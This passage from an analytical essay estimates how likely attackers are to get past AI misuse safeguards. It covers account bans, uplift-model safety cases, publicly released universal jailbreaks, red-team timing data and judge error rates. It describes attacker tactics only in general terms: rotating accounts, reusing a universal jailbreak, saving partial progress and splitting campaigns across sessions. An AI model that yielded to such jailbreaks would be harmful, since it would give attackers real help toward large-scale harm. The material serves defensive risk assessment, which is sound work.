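The last column fits ten unrelated people with different goals better than one person who opens ten accounts, because the same person usually returns with the same request. Suppose one request in ten succeeds on 1% of attempts and the rest never work, so the average is still 0.1%. With a 1% ban rate, one account succeeds 5% of the time. Ten accounts used on the same request succeed 10% of the time rather than 61%, because nine in ten requests never work on any account.

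Both the attacker and the company can also carry knowledge from one account to the next. The attacker remembers what they learned from earlier accounts, which raises p. The company may recognize the attacker, which raises b or lowers p. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI improved how its safeguards use context across conversations and made the model more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk. A returning attacker could therefore do better or worse than a new one.

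The ban rate isn't constant either. A company may suspend or warn an account before banning it, so the first few failures carry little risk of a ban. If the ban always came after the 100th failure, one account would have a 9.5% chance of success, almost the same as with a constant 1% ban rate. But an attacker who knew the limit could stop just short of it.

Bans also complicate the survival curves described earlier. If an analyst treats a banned account as a campaign that stopped early, the curve estimates how often attackers would succeed without bans. Even that estimate is right only if banned attackers would have done as well as the others. In the example with a 1% ban rate, the curve would climb toward 100%, although only 9.1% of accounts succeed. To estimate success with bans in place, the analyst has to count a ban as a final outcome, which statisticians call a competing risk.

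### From red-team hours to attackers' success

A ban may only delay an attacker who can get another account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures safeguards by how long they delay attackers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The one in this paper is for a hypothetical developer. It considers novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who each spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

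Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a project would need. Members of a red team then try to get them answered, which gives a curve for each member showing how many requests they fulfilled over time. The developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it, because actually banning them would waste their time and make the results noisier. A separate team measures the replacement time by trying to evade identity checks. With p at 0.1% and b at 1%, an attacker would lose ten accounts on average before the first success, so if replacing each one took three days, bans would add a month.

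An "uplift model" converts these times into risk. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day when the AI has no safeguards, and E(r) the time needed to evade safeguards on r requests. The model assumes that safeguards delay an attacker's progress without otherwise changing it:

chance of success with safeguards after time r/Q + E(r) = chance without safeguards after time r/Q.

The developer averages the chance of success over how long attackers are willing to work, then multiplies this average by the number of campaigns and the damage per success. The risk that the AI adds is the result minus the risk that would exist without it.

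Suppose a project needs 60 answers, a novice can use three a day, and there are ten attackers a year. Someone who gets all 60 answers has a 10% chance of causing harm, and no one can cause harm without all of them.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Two extra days of work for every answer | 140 | 5% | 0.05 |
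| 30 days to find a universal jailbreak, then no delay | 50 | 30% | 0.3 |

The shape of E(r) therefore shows whether requests share a weakness. The time keeps growing with the number of answers if each one needs a new jailbreak, but nearly all of it comes before the first answer if one jailbreak works on every request. A test that measured only the time to the first answer would make the 30-day safeguard look 15 times as strong as the two-day one, although the 30-day safeguard prevents far fewer successes.

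Clymer and colleagues make their estimate cautious by letting red-teamers answer the easiest requests first, while real attackers need particular answers in a particular order. They also require red-teamers to be more skilled on average than novices. This requirement does less to prevent underestimating risk when there are many attackers, because the most successful few may account for most of the risk, and a small red team reveals little about them.

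The model assumes that campaigns are independent. Calculating expected harm doesn't require independence, but it does require the correct average chance of success, which can change for all campaigns at once when a jailbreak becomes public.

### When a universal jailbreak becomes public

Clymer and colleagues address that case with a "what if" simulation in which attackers start at random times and work for different lengths of time. On a chosen day, someone releases a universal jailbreak, and from then on the AI behaves as though it had no safeguards. Attackers keep the progress they have already made. For example, if an attacker has reached a 2% chance of success with safeguards in place, the simulation finds the point at which an attacker without safeguards would have reached 2% and continues from there at the faster pace.

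Risk rises gradually because a project takes time even with the jailbreak. With the example settings, risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the release. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing that risk is heading toward the threshold, so it has time to act.

The margin is based on the assumption that the release doesn't change how many people attack or when they start, although a working public jailbreak would probably attract more attackers. The month begins only when the developer notices the problem, so a jailbreak that stayed secret for more than two months would use up the margin. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, which makes late discovery more likely.

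Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a response time of a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. By 2026 this was a practical concern for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model, without expert guidance, built a working attack on a widely used browser. The model took 29 hours to succeed against a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. An attacker would still have to use the exploit against real targets, but a month looks far too long to respond to misuse of a model like this.

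Most of the safety case's inputs rest on expert judgment. Experts estimate the number of attackers, their patience, the damage per success, and the chance of success without AI. They also use capability tests to estimate how much an AI without safeguards would help, and decide whether the red team's requests are representative. The red team measures only the time needed to evade safeguards. A tenfold error in the number of attackers changes the estimated harm tenfold, however carefully the red team worked. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and it is probably most useful for identifying the assumptions its conclusion depends on.

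### Arguments from the number of steps

The public case for a more recent model relies less on numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so a single harmful answer matters less than a universal jailbreak. A serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the effort required of the attacker would rise exponentially.

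The chance of completing an attack falls exponentially with the number of steps only if a failure destroys earlier progress. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and each step needs a jailbreak that works 10% of the time. If one failure destroys all progress, the chance of completing the attack is 1 in 10^50. If the attacker can save the results and retry the failed step, the attack takes 500 attempts on average, and the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Bans help most when losing an account also means losing the work, but an attacker can often avoid that loss by keeping a copy.

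A universal jailbreak removes most of the obstacle in either case. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, including some that allowed long agentic tasks. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

In the Astra card, OpenAI assesses cyber risk mainly at the level of whole campaigns, because a user can combine individually permitted steps from different sessions and accounts into something harmful. Counting attempts separately for each account would miss such a campaign.

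### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's testing provides some of the few public figures on how long it takes to break AI safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives details of the two biological misuse tests mentioned earlier. On the system that took ten minutes, an expert only had to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak, while the system that took seven hours required a new universal jailbreak. For cyber requests, The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. On GPT-5.6, its testers often needed only hours.

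These times aren't direct estimates of how long an attacker would need. The GPT-5.6 testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and each classifier's verdict, which outsiders can't. The institute also expects novices to take far longer than its experts.

One discovery also gives only a rough estimate of the average time to a discovery. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate, a single discovery after seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. Much of the fortyfold rise between the two systems could therefore be due to luck, though the need for a new method instead of a public one is separate evidence of improvement.

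When many people search at once, the first discovery can come quickly even if each person is slow. If a novice needs 1,000 hours on average and 500 novices search independently at constant rates, the first success comes after about two hours of work each. In practice it would take longer, because novices have to learn the basics before they have much chance of success. But once one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, the rest no longer need to search.

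The $14,200 figure for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't apply to experts like these, because it comes from a test of fixed combinations of techniques.

### Choosing a model for the question

The right calculation depends on the question, and each one tends to go wrong in a particular way.

| Question | Model | Data it needs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will someone set on one request succeed? | Beta-binomial | Attempts and successes for each request | Often too low; too high if some requests are unbreakable |
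| Will someone who picks a random request each time succeed? | Compounding the average rate | Overall success rate | Too low if the attacker can spot easy requests; too high if the picks are related |
| Will an attacker who learns succeed? | Survival curve over whole campaigns | When and why each campaign ended | Too low if real attackers learn faster |
| Will an account succeed before a ban? | Ban formula | Success and ban rates per attempt | Too high if requests differ in difficulty |
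| Will a new method or attacker succeed? | Hierarchical model | Request, method and attacker for every attempt | Too low if the test lacks the best methods |
| How dangerous is the worst prompt in heavy traffic? | Line through the highest scores | Success probability of each prompt | Too low if new kinds of prompt appear |
| Could many attacks succeed at once? | Common-cause model | Results from many model versions | Too low if nobody has found the weakness |
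| Will an attack pass every layer? | Joint miss rate | Every layer's verdict on the same inputs | Too low if attackers adapt to the whole system |
| How much harm will occur in a year? | Uplift model | Red-team times and expert estimates | Either direction |

The same data can therefore support very different risk estimates. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 100 requests and succeed 100 times, an average rate of 1%. The successes fall on 22 requests, in the pattern of the Beta example. The table shows the chance that an attacker who makes up to 100 attempts succeeds at least once.

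| Attacker | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Keeps to one randomly chosen request, with a 1% chance of a ban after each failure | 17% |
| Keeps to one randomly chosen request, with no bans | 22% |
| Same, but each attempt is ten times as effective as the testers' | 37% |
| Picks a new request at random for every attempt | 63% |
| Knows which of ten randomly chosen requests is easiest | 87% |

Only the 63% figure comes from compounding the average rate. The counts rule out some explanations. If every request had a 1% success rate per attempt, about 63 of them would have broken, and if every attempt succeeded or failed together, the test would have recorded either no successes or 10,000. But the counts can't show which row describes real attackers, which would take evidence about their goals and skill, such as records of past misuse.

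### What a test report should state

A reader can choose between these calculations only if the report gives the number of attempts per request and defines an attempt. OpenAI's Astra card gives some of this information for multi-turn jailbreaks, where a model allowed n attempts passes only if it resists all n. But for indirect prompt injections, the card's 99.79% resistance in internal tests is an average over queries, so it can't be compounded to estimate the risk from repeated attempts in a particular scenario.

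The most useful addition would be the number of successes and attempts for every request. The beta-binomial fit that Feng and colleagues use needs nothing else. If the attacker didn't adapt, the counts also give success rates for smaller numbers of attempts. For a request with s successes in n attempts, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the record include at least one success is

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

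where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Two successes in 100 attempts give a 19% chance for k = 10. For an adaptive attacker the order matters, so the report should instead state when each campaign first succeeded, or when and why it stopped.

Reports should also state whether the wording, the model's sampling, the attacker or only the judge varied between attempts. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a hundred attempts were separate or repeats of the same one. The attacker's knowledge also affects how strong the evidence is. Much of OpenAI's testing of Astra used access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so a given number of failed attacks in that testing is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the same number by outsiders.

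Finally, a report should give the judge's false positive and false negative rates. Rechecking apparent successes, as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* does, can't find real successes that the first judge missed. Timm and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of real successes.

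The judge missed a third of real successes in biology, so a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% the researchers required to call it universal. This may partly explain why they found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the same test found ten for Grok 4.3. The validation sample also contained no real successes against the two most robust models in it, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the judge's miss rate is unknown for the kind of model where a count of zero matters most.
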